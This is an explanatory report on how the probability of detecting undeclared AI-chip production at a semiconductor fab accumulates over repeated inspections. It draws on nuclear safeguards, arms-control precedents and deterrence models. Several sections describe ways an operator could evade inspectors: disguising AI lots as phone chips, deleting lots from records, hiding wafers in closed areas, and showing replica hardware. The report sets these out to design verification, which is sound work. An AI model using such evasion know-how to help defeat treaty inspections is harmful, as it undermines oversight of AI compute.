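# How the chance of detecting a violation accumulates over repeated inspections of a chip fab

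## What inspectors would check in a chip fab

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips. Few fabs can make the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to cap or track production of those chips. Some proposals would send inspectors to the fabs to look for undeclared production. Here, a visit means one on-site inspection of a declared fab, in which inspectors test a random sample of wafers, the silicon discs that a fab turns into chips.

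A single visit has a modest chance of finding a small violation because inspectors test only a few wafers out of tens of thousands. A long series of visits can make detection almost certain or barely more likely than after the first visit, depending mostly on how long the violation lasts and whether each visit offers a new chance of finding it. No inspection regime for fabs exists, so the evidence comes from probability theory, nuclear safeguards (the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons) and other fields in which inspectors return to the same sites.

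### Wafers, lots, dies and cycle time

A wafer in a modern fab is a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. The fab builds chips on it layer by layer, first the transistors and then the wiring that connects them. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film through a mask, and then etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of such steps. The pattern repeats across the wafer in a grid, and each rectangle is a die, a single chip without its casing. Yield is the share of dies that work. The finished wafer goes to testing, sawing and packaging, often in another building or another company's plant. Packaging joins an AI die to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that feed the processor.

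Wafers move through a fab in lots, which are batches of typically 25 wafers that share a closed carrier and go through the same steps. Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to get from the first process step to the last. For advanced chips it is months, much of it spent waiting in queues. A fab therefore holds far more wafers than it starts in any one week. The number in process equals the number started per month multiplied by the cycle time in months.

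### How an undeclared run could pass through

The same machines can make phone chips and AI chips, and the combination of masks and recipe determines which a batch of wafers becomes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, that some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips.

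An operator who wanted to make AI chips in secret would therefore not need a secret factory. The fab's production software ties the number on each carrier to a product. The operator could enter a lot of AI chips as declared phone chips, load the AI chip's masks when that lot reached the lithography machines, and let the carrier circulate among thousands of others that look like it. The lot would count towards the declared number of wafers started. The operator would have to account for the missing phone chips, but could attribute a shortfall of a percent or so to scrap or slightly poor yield.

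For now, an undeclared run is more plausible in a declared fab than in a secret one, because building a secret fab would be much harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold for some years.

In the nearest real case, the fab itself did not know where its chips were ending up. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened a Huawei 910B AI accelerator and found a die from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). US export rules restricted such supplies to Huawei. The die matched one that TSMC had made for another customer, the Chinese firm Sophgo, according to Cao's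 *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (2025), which cites Reuters. Sophgo denied any direct business link with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* puts the number of matching chips at nearly 3 million.

A foundry cannot tell from a design who developed it or who will use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The order was in Sophgo's name, and the chip was connected to Huawei only after a teardown of a finished product. Inspectors in a fab would have a harder job than TSMC had in checking its customers, because the fab's own operator would be hiding the violation, but they too could examine the chips.

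AI chips and phone processors clearly differ in size on a fully patterned wafer. A wafer fits about 65 large AI dies of around 800 square millimetres each, or more than 600 phone processors of around 100 square millimetres. Scher and colleagues consider the two kinds of chip easy to tell apart because the AI chip has a large HBM capacity and circuits for multiplying matrices. Of these two features, only the circuits would help inspectors inside the fab, because the memory is added during packaging. Even the circuits would be little help in a wafer's first days, when it has hardly any pattern.

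In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sound much more pessimistic about checking advanced chips, but they are considering the harder task of proving that a chip contains no hidden modification. They write that no known technique can image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers without destroying the chip, and that destroying one chip proves nothing about the next. An inspector who only needs to notice that a lot of "phone chips" consists of AI chips can do so with a far less detailed examination. Their other objection also applies to this easier task. Foundries and chip designers depend on trade secrets, and their governments would resist anything that let foreign inspectors study the process closely.

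Examining the silicon, however closely, would not reveal some violations. If an agreement caps the number of AI chips and the operator makes more of an authorised design than it declares, the extra wafers are identical to the declared ones. Inspectors would then have to count wafers and reconcile the count with the records.

### What the proposals ask of inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. Three of the proposals include inspections of chip fabs. Six include some form of chip production tracking, a broader idea that could rely on paperwork, cameras or chip registries as well as visits. One proposal includes neither.

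*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of a fab visit. Inspectors would identify the lithography machines to learn what kind of chip the plant can make, and would use the number of machines or the floor area to put an upper bound on output. They could also examine a sample of chips, "potentially midway through production", to confirm that they contain whatever governance mechanisms the agreement requires. Wasil and colleagues foresee operators evading inspection by concealing manufacturing capability.

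In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would have inspectors check whether a fab has the capacity it claims and whether it is producing or distributing chips without authorisation. The inspectors' tools would include cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin within a year. They also suggest testing a small number of randomly selected chips against the approved design. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on getting around the rules.

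Harack and colleagues identify fabrication as a choke point where verifiers could confirm that hardware matches its expected design, but they leave the details of the supply chain to other publications. Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring AI chips at fabrication, halt AI chip production at any plant where monitoring is not feasible, and allow for annual production limits. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

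Other papers suggest what might count as a violation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions two rules that fab inspections could verify: a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses new chips that outperform old ones, and proposes inferring their performance from the designs or from independent teardowns.

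None of these works sets a number of visits per year to a fab or a number of wafers to test there. The closest figures are for other settings. Wasil and colleagues cite the 18 inspections a year under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, as a precedent for visits to data centres. Harack and colleagues refer to calculations by the researcher Yonadav Shavit of how many inspectors it takes to reach a given chance of catching a cheat, but those calculations concern AI chips already in use.

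The omission is understandable in surveys of what is possible, but it leaves open whether the visits would work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as feasible now, but warns that they are labour-intensive and leave gaps that only continuous monitoring would close, so the number of visits has to be weighed against the labour they require. The small number of sites helps, as Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and Scher and colleagues think that two or three plants probably handle the process generation used for most of these chips. The second figure may not hold, because TSMC is now bringing its newer 2-nanometre process into production at several fabs (Shilov, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, 2026).

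### An illustrative fab and two violations

No proposal supplies the numbers, so this section uses an imaginary fab. It starts 20,000 wafers a month, in lots of 25, and has a cycle time of three months, so it holds 60,000 wafers in process at any moment. It makes phone processors and other permitted chips on equipment that could also make AI chips. Inspectors may sample any wafer in process. The illicit share, f, is the fraction of the wafers open to sampling that belong to undeclared production.

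These are round assumptions, though the size of the plant is realistic. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports 100 million chips a year for a single customer, Apple. If most of those are phone-sized, with about 600 good chips per wafer, making them takes about 170,000 wafers a year, or 14,000 a month. The three-month cycle time is a rule of thumb for advanced processors. A slower process would leave more wafers in the building.

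The operator of this fab might commit either of two violations. In the continuing violation, it starts 200 illicit wafers a month for years, within the declared total of 20,000. Once the first of these wafers have finished processing, 600 of the 60,000 wafers in process are illicit, and f stays at 1%. The other violation is a short run, in which the operator starts illicit wafers at the same rate but stops after two and a half months, with 500 wafers in all. The illicit share peaks at 500 in 60,000, a little over 0.8%. Because the last of these wafers leave within six months of the first start, far fewer visits have any chance of catching them.

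How many AI chips is that? A common approximation for the number of dies on a wafer of diameter d, each die having area S, is

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. With d = 300 mm and S = 800 mm², the result is 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies. If 60% of them work, a wafer provides about 40 good dies, and the 500 wafers of the short run provide about 20,000. The yield, or share of dies that work, is the least certain of these numbers. At 40% the run would give 13,000 good dies, and at 80% it would give 26,000. Some accelerators join two large dies in one package, which halves the number of accelerators without reducing their combined computing power.

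| | Continuing violation | Short run |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit wafers started per month | 200 (8 lots) | 200 (8 lots) |
| Duration of starts | years | 2.5 months |
| Most illicit wafers in process at once | 600 | 500 |
| Highest illicit share (f) | 1% | 0.83% |
| Total illicit wafers | 2,400 a year | 500 |
| Working AI dies, at 40 per wafer | about 96,000 a year | about 20,000 |

Twenty thousand chips are few compared with the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide, but they would matter under a strict agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip of 2022. It also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a total that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach. If each illicit die matched an H100, the 20,000 chips would have 1,250 times the computing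 power of 16 H100s and, with perfect scaling, could do the same training in about 14 hours. The chips would also be hard to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance can reliably detect data centres of roughly 10,000 H100s or more, and an operator could spread 20,000 over three smaller sites.

Both violations are small compared with the Sophgo affair, which involved nearly 3 million chips. At 40 good dies per wafer, that many chips would take about 75,000 wafers, or almost four months of the imaginary fab's full capacity. Smaller dies would require fewer wafers.

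The agreement is assumed to last ten years. Arms control offers a precedent for inspections over such a period. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections at designated sites for thirteen years. The fab would start 2.4 million wafers in ten years. A continuing violation that lasted all ten years would account for 24,000 of those wafers, or close to a million AI dies, and a single short run would account for 500 wafers.

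## What a detection target has to specify

A detection target has to specify the size of the violation and a deadline for finding it, as well as the chance of detection. If the parties to an agreement ask only for "90% confidence" that inspectors would catch undeclared AI chip production at the imaginary fab, nobody can plan visits from that request. Size matters because inspectors who test a few hundred of the 60,000 wafers in process are much more likely to pick an illicit one if there are 600 than if there are 60. The detection deadline is the time after a violation starts by which detection must come to be useful. Learning about the short run a year after its chips went into a data centre would achieve little. A complete target might be a 50% chance of catching an undeclared run of 500 wafers within six months of the first illicit wafer start.

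### One violation, one year or the whole agreement

Even with the size and deadline fixed, people can quote three different probabilities for the same inspections. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of catching any one short run in time, independently of the others. If the operator makes two runs in a year, the chance of catching at least one that year is 36%. If it makes one run a year for ten years, the chance of catching at least one over the life of the agreement is 89%. An official could truthfully claim nearly 90% confidence, although each run would have an 80% chance of getting through. On average, the operator would complete 3.6 runs, yielding about 71,000 working dies, before inspectors caught one or the agreement ended.

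The 89% chance of detection does not apply to an operator that cheats only once in the ten years. The chance of detection over the whole agreement rises with the number of violations, which nobody knows in advance, so it makes a poor target.

For the continuing violation, the annual and ten-year figures are both chances of detecting the same violation. A 20% chance per year again accumulates to 89% over ten years, but only to 49% over three. In those three years, the operator starts enough wafers for about 288,000 working dies.

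### How nuclear safeguards set the numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear safeguards inspections, faced this problem in the 1970s. The objective of its model safeguards agreement is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agreement does not define "timely" or "significant", so a group of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, had to do so. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the group spent several years on the task and identified four quantities that needed numerical values.

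The significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The detection time is the longest acceptable gap between a diversion and its discovery. The other two are the detection probability and the false-alarm probability, which is the chance of raising an alarm when nobody has diverted anything. The group submitted its values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as guidelines, not requirements. The significant quantity is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235. The probabilities usually quoted from the 1977 advice are 90 to 95% for detection and no more than 5% for false alarms.

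The detection time was supposed to match the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The IAEA's later timeliness goals, which it uses to set how often it inspects, are longer for some materials.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
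| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The size and the deadline both follow from what it takes to build a bomb, but the detection probability does not. Nothing about plutonium makes 90% a better choice than 60%. The United States proposed its own criteria in a diplomatic cable, including ranges for detection and false-alarm probabilities. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, noted that these criteria were not based on a formal study.

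Cochran considers the goals far too loose. He argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. He accepts 7–10 days as the conversion time for metal, because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month goal therefore lets a state finish the parts before inspectors are due to notice anything. He thinks a shorter goal would not solve the problem, because even ten days is too short for the IAEA to write a report and for diplomats to act on it. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold such material.

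The IAEA also fell short of the goals it had. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) reports that in 2000, inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material and the timeliness goal at 85%. Direct-use material can go into a bomb without further enrichment or transmutation. Inspectors met the quantity goal at six of nine enrichment plants. These figures measure whether inspectors completed the required checks, not the share of diversions they would have caught. The IAEA's report for 2015 no longer gave figures for how often inspectors met the goals.

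A chip agreement would need its own significant quantity. Under the 16-H100 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, even the dies from one wafer would matter. No affordable sampling plan would reliably find one wafer among 60,000, so fab inspectors would have to aim to detect a larger quantity. The size of data centre that a state could hide suggests an upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its facilities, others cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 20,000 dies of the short run fall within that range, which is a reason to catch them at the fab. The equivalent of the conversion time would be the time from the first illicit wafer start to a working cluster.

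### Numbers without a derivation

European safeguards include a more modest target for stores of spent nuclear fuel. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, found the official procedure unclear and reconstructed a rule that reproduces its numbers. Under this rule, the IAEA makes the fewest unannounced inspections each year that give every store in a country at least a 20% chance of being inspected. Most countries have so few stores that one inspection is enough. Germany has 16 stores and gets four inspections, which they calculate gives each store about a 21% chance. They note that the official documents don't justify the 20% figure.

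The 20% is also only the chance that inspectors turn up. The chance of detection is lower if they check only a sample of the seals on the fuel casks, or if they arrive before the diversion. But the unannounced visits supplement regular inspections by Euratom, the European safeguards authority, so the 20% was not meant to provide all the assurance.

The best-known dispute over a number of inspections dates from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections of suspicious events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from seismology, as *Proving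 the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out. Inspections also created opportunities for spying, and the two sides disagreed on other points, including inspection procedures. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Averell Harriman, who negotiated that treaty for the United States, testified in 1973 that some American experts had thought three inspections enough, because even a spot check would make the Soviets unwilling to run the risk. He added that the experts wanted to search a large area by helicopter and drill many boreholes on each visit, and that the Soviets would never have agreed to this. The testimony appears in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a book on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

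The chapter roughly calculates how much drilling an inspection might take. A five-kiloton explosion would leave traces under about 0.4 square kilometres, while seismographs could at best narrow the location to about 100 square kilometres. One borehole would have a 1 in 250 chance of finding the evidence, so inspectors would need 125 holes for a 50% chance and 225 for a 90% chance. The chapter presents these figures with caution, because further seismic measurements on the site could narrow the search. Still, three inspections with 225 holes each would have been far more likely to find the evidence than seven with ten holes each, and the famous figures of three and seven inspections did not specify the number of holes.

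Later American practice was explicit about the size of violation to be detected and the deadline for detecting it, but not about the probability of detection. The United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. How confident it must be is a matter of judgement, and Woolf describes the evaluation of compliance as essentially political. Daley expects similar arguments about how large an undeclared AI training run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. Opponents of an agreement could present every conceivable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it.

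### When a modest chance of detection deters

Harriman's experts relied on deterrence. The IAEA does too. It describes safeguards as a deterrent because they introduce the risk of early detection, though it adds that this matters in very few cases, if any.

The argument rests on several premises. A state compares what it expects from cheating with what it gets from complying, which counts as zero. If inspectors catch the violation before the deadline, the state loses an amount L. If they do not, it gains an amount G. The state knows the probability of timely detection, D, and expects the loss to follow whenever detection does. Cheating then does not pay when

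D × L > (1 − D) × G, or equivalently D > 1/(1 + L/G)

Avenhaus and Krieger derive the same threshold for a game in which the inspector wins only by finding the violation within a critical time. A 10% chance of detection deters a state only if its loss from being caught is more than nine times its gain from succeeding. At 20%, the loss must be more than four times the gain, and at 50%, it must exceed the gain.

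D is the chance of catching one particular violation in time, so the formula doesn't use the 89% chance of detection over ten years. An operator might plan a series of short runs, keeping the chips from each successful one and stopping when inspectors catch it. Each run carries the same risk and reward, so if the first is worthwhile at D = 20%, the later ones are too, even though inspectors will probably catch the operator eventually.

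Nobody has reliable values for L and G. Avenhaus and Krieger report that safeguards practitioners have not tried to estimate them, so their own analysis mostly covers how quickly inspectors would detect a violation. Experience is also of little help. An IAEA official quoted by SIPRI observed that effective safeguards are hard to evaluate because they leave few diversions to count.

The premise about punishment is doubtful. Suppose a state believes the other parties have only a one-in-three chance of punishing it after detection. If detection at least stops the run, a 10% chance of detection deters the state only when the punishment exceeds 27 times the gain. A slow response weakens deterrence further. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that a serious international reaction may take weeks or months, longer than the conversion times for some nuclear materials, and by then the state may already have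 what it wanted.

A very large gain causes just as much trouble. If a violator would gain four times as much from success as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need a detection probability above 80% to deter it. Some people expect a lead in advanced AI to bring a lasting strategic advantage, and Daley thinks that a country that expects this from its own lead would have no incentive to accept monitoring. Faster detection can help by reducing the gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, and that with near-real-time checks a decisive move might have to succeed within hours. Periodic visits to a fab cannot work at that speed, but they could limit how many chips a violator collects before detection.

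*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. In its example, a detection probability of about 32% within 12 months is enough to deter a secret advance, but a country that went ahead anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. A 32% target could therefore suit a government that wants to deter a rational rival, but not one that wants to be fairly sure of catching a violation.

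The deadline in Gan's model also gets shorter as the pause continues. The follower would initially need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need only 5.7, because both countries' computing power keeps growing. Inspectors would then have less than half as long to find a violation. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates. A cap on chip production would make the deadline shrink more slowly by slowing the growth in computing power.

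### The cheat who has to stay hidden every time

Work from 2026 on verifying the use of AI hardware offers a more hopeful argument. A state that secretly breaks an agreement wants to keep looking compliant, so it is what cryptographers call a covert adversary. Unlike an open attacker, it cannot fail and try again, because the first detected violation exposes it. Inspectors can therefore add imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

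This reasoning suits the continuing violation, in which the operator has to hide illicit wafers from every visit for years. It is less reassuring about a single short run, which the operator has to hide for less than six months. It also requires unmistakable evidence of a violation. If the operator can blame missing phone chips on poor yield, a discrepancy in the records may lead to an argument instead of a penalty.

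A violator can also choose where to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a verification regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will cheat there. The estimate ignores differences in cost between ways of cheating and the option of spreading small violations across several. If an operator could divert finished chips from a packaging plant with a 5% risk of detection, raising the chance of detection at the fab from 20% to 60% would not make that diversion any riskier.

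## How detection probability grows from one visit to many

The 10% and 20% chances of detection in the last examples were assumptions. At the imaginary fab, the chance that one visit finds the violation depends on three numbers: how many wafers inspectors test (n), the illicit share (f), and how often the test recognises an illicit wafer (r). Scher and Thiergart propose testing only "a small number" of randomly selected chips, so it matters how likely a small sample is to reveal the violation, on one visit and over many.

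### The chance that one visit finds the violation

A randomly drawn wafer exposes the operator only if it is illicit, which has probability f, and if the test then recognises it, which has probability r. Each wafer therefore has a chance r × f of exposing the violation and a chance 1 − rf of failing to. The violation gets through the visit only if all n wafers fail, which has probability (1 − rf)ⁿ. The per-visit detection probability is what remains:

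p = 1 − (1 − r f)ⁿ

For the continuing violation, f is 1%. If inspectors test ten wafers with a perfect test (r = 1), they miss the violation with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so p is 9.6%, rounded to 10% from here on. For the short run at its peak, f is 0.83%, and testing ten wafers the same way gives a p of 8%.

For small samples, p is close to n × r × f. It is slightly lower because a sample sometimes contains two illicit wafers, and detecting one is enough to detect the violation. The gap grows with sample size. For a sample of 100 wafers, n × r × f is 100%, but p is only 63%.

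The formula assumes that inspectors put each wafer back before drawing the next. In practice they would not test the same wafer twice, which makes the true chance of detection very slightly higher. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the international standard for checking plant shipments for pests, allows the simpler formula when the sample is less than 5% of the lot, which at the fab would be fewer than 3,000 wafers.

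Inspectors have to sample wafers from many carriers. The 60,000 wafers travel in 2,400 carriers, and 24 of those hold illicit lots. If inspectors tested ten wafers from a single carrier, they would be checking only one lot, with a 1% chance of picking an illicit one. Testing one wafer from each of ten randomly chosen carriers brings the chance back to 10%. The IPPC standard warns of the same effect with pests, which tend to cluster.

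### What lowers the chance in practice

A perfect test is unlikely, and under the plant standard inspectors should not assume one, because some infections show no symptoms and people make mistakes. If 1% of a large shipment is infested, inspectors need to sample 299 units for a 95% chance of detection with a perfect test, 373 with a test that detects 80% of infested units, and 598 with one that detects half. If a fab test could not recognise barely patterned wafers in the first nine days of a 90-day cycle, r could be at most 0.9. Sampling ten wafers would then give at most an 8.6% chance of detection if 1% of wafers were in violation.

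The violator can influence r as well. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger et al., 2021) explains how this works with nuclear material. Inspectors measure a sample of items and count an item as defective if its measurement differs from the declared amount by more than three times the instrument's standard error. If a state empties a few containers, any instrument would detect the loss, but those containers will probably not be in the sample. If it takes a little from many containers, some will be in the sample, but the measurements may not reveal the loss. The IAEA calculates the detection probability for a range of such strategies and reports the lowest. A fab operator could try something similar by choosing an AI chip with small dies, which would look more like phone chips.

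An operator might also show inspectors a fake. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas of the missing servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Against replicas like these, a test that only reads serial numbers has an r near zero, however many servers inspectors sample. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and checking the labels for signs of tampering.

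They also warn that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there. At a fab, the list of wafers would come from the operator's own production software. If the operator deleted half of the illicit lots from that list, f would fall to 0.5% and p to 4.9%. Inspectors could guard against this by counting carriers or by randomly sampling storage positions instead of lot numbers.

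Arms control planners took the completeness of such a list seriously. Around 1980, the United States was considering hiding its MX nuclear missiles among thousands of shelters, and needed a way to show that it had not hidden extra ones. *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980) describes a proposal in which both sides and a neutral party would certify a set of 4,000 numbered balls, one for each shelter, before anyone drew the shelters to inspect. A fab's list, unlike a list of fixed shelters, changes every day, so inspectors would have to repeat the check on every visit.

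Closed areas can lower p the most. To protect trade secrets, an agreement might keep inspectors out of part of the building. This doesn't affect p if the illicit wafers are evenly spread, because 1% of the wafers elsewhere are still illicit. Suppose, however, that the closed area holds 6,000 wafers and the operator moves 18 of its 24 illicit lots there before the visit. Only 150 of the 54,000 wafers that inspectors can reach are then illicit, or 0.28%, and testing ten wafers gives only a 2.7% chance of detection. If the operator moves all 24 lots, p is zero. Inspectors can compensate for a test that misses half of the illicit wafers by testing twice as many, but a larger sample doesn't help if all the illicit wafers are in the closed area.

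### Compounding over visits

Repeating an inspection can make detection likely even when a single visit would probably miss the violation. In the MX study, 200 missiles were legal and the owner declared the other 3,800 shelters empty. If the owner had hidden 200 extra missiles in those shelters, inspecting 100 at random would almost certainly have found one. With only 20 extra missiles, the chance would have been 41%. Berinati and Henry thought the odds of detecting such low-level cheating might be unacceptable, but added that this could depend on how often inspectors visited.

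Suppose the 20 extra missiles stay where they are and inspectors draw a fresh 100 shelters each time. The violation gets through one round with probability 59%, two rounds with 34%, and five rounds with 7%. Five rounds therefore have a 93% chance of finding it. In general, a violation gets through k visits with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the cumulative detection probability is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Quantifying Late Detection in MC&A for Item Inventories*, a training course in nuclear material accounting, illustrates the same rule with Russian roulette. A player who spins the cylinder before every shot has an 83% chance of surviving one shot, a 48% chance of surviving four and a 16% chance of surviving ten. In another example, an insider who has tampered with a nuclear store has a 10% chance of escaping detection at each stocktaking. The chance of escaping detection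 falls to 1% over two stocktakings and 0.1% over three.

Those stocktakings each catch the insider nine times out of ten. The fab's inspectors have the opposite odds, so they need many more visits. Two visits give 19% and ten give 65%. To find how many visits reach a target T, set the cumulative probability equal to T and take logarithms:

k = ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − p)

For a 90% target at p = 10%, this is −2.303 / −0.105, or 21.9, so inspectors need 22 visits. The table gives the results for other values of p, and roughly how many wafers inspectors must test per visit to reach each value when f is 1% and the test is perfect.

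| Per-visit detection probability (p) | Wafers per visit | Visits for 50% | Visits for 90% | Visits for 95% | Average wait, in visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 14 | 45 | 59 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 22 | 29 | 10 |
| 25% | 29 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| 50% | 69 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The average number of visits needed to find a violation, m, is 1/p, where p is the chance that any one visit finds it. Inspectors always make the first visit, and with probability 1 − p it finds nothing and they face the same average wait again. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. At p = 10% the average is ten visits, but inspectors have a better than even chance of finding the violation by the seventh, because a few violations that last much longer pull the average up.

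At one visit per quarter, 22 visits take five and a half years. By then the operator of the continuing violation would have started enough wafers for more than half a million working AI dies. Over the ten years of the agreement, 40 quarterly visits give a 98.5% chance of detection. The first ten visits contribute 65 percentage points of that, and the last ten contribute less than three.

### Why only the total number of wafers counts

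In the table, multiplying the wafers per visit by the visits needed for a 90% chance of detection gives 225, 220, 261 and 276. These totals would all be close to 230 if inspectors could make a fraction of a visit. At 69 wafers per visit, for example, 3.3 visits would be enough, but inspectors have to make four.

The reason is simple. Suppose inspectors test n₁ wafers on the first visit, n₂ on the second, and so on up to nₖ. A continuing violation keeps f at the same level throughout, so its chance of getting through all the visits is

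(1 − rf)^n₁ × (1 − rf)^n₂ × … × (1 − rf)^nₖ = (1 − rf)^N

where N is the total number of wafers tested. The number of visits has dropped out. With f at 1% and a perfect test, 230 wafers give a 90% chance of detection and 299 give 95%. Inspectors could test the 230 wafers in one visit, in ten visits of 23, or in 23 visits of ten. (The earlier figure of 22 visits comes from rounding p up from 9.6% to 10%. Without rounding, 40 visits of ten wafers give 98.2% instead of 98.5%.)

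More frequent visits can still bring detection forward. Testing 40 wafers once a year or ten wafers every quarter gives a 33% chance of detection after one full year and 98.2% after ten. But if the illicit share reaches 1% just after a visit, the next annual visit is twelve months away. The average time to detection is then 3.0 years with annual visits and 2.6 years with quarterly ones. Quarterly visits also have an 18% chance of finding the violation within the first six months, before any annual visit takes place.

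The gain mostly disappears if the illicit share reaches 1% at a random point in the year. The annual visit might then come eleven months later or the next day, and it tests four times as many wafers as a quarterly visit. On average, quarterly visits find the violation less than two weeks sooner.

### A published calculation for North Korea

When disarmament talks had raised the prospect of inspections in North Korea, Kim and Ham (2018) asked in *Exploring Possibilities* how many sites inspectors would have to search for a 90% chance of catching a violation. One of their examples is the Yongbyon nuclear complex, which has about 400 buildings. They assumed that a few buildings hid something illegal, such as fissile material, and that inspectors who entered one of these had a 90% chance of recognising the violation. For each number of inspections, they simulated 1,000 random selections of buildings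 and counted how often inspectors found at least one violation.

Inspectors had to search 164 of the 400 buildings if five were in violation, 91 if ten were, and 48 if 20 were. If only one was in violation, they had to search all 400, because they had only a 90% chance of recognising it if they searched it. With five in violation, each has a 41% chance of being among the 164 searched and a 90% chance of being recognised if it is, which gives a 37% chance of detection. The chance that all five escape is therefore 0.63⁵, or about 10%.

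Inspectors in this model never search the same building twice. If they picked at random from all the buildings each time, they would need 204 searches instead of 164. Fab inspectors could not rule out wafers in this way from one quarterly visit to the next, because with a cycle time of three months, new wafers would have replaced the ones they tested last time.

Kim and Ham also fix the number of violating sites rather than their share of all sites, so inspectors have more to search as the search area grows. If ten of North Korea's estimated 14,000 underground facilities were violating sites, inspectors would have to search about 3,200 facilities. The IAEA had around 300 inspectors. Inspections also grow with the size of a fab. If 600 illicit wafers were in process among 120,000 instead of 60,000, inspectors would have to check 460 wafers instead of 230 for a 90% chance of detection.

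Their calculation assumes that every site is equally likely to be in violation and that inspectors choose sites at random. They regard it as a baseline that good intelligence would improve on. The model excludes sites that inspectors don't know about or that North Korea refuses to open. Their example is political prison camps, which raise the same problem as closed areas in a fab. They also doubt that North Korea would hide anything at Yongbyon, since everyone would look there.

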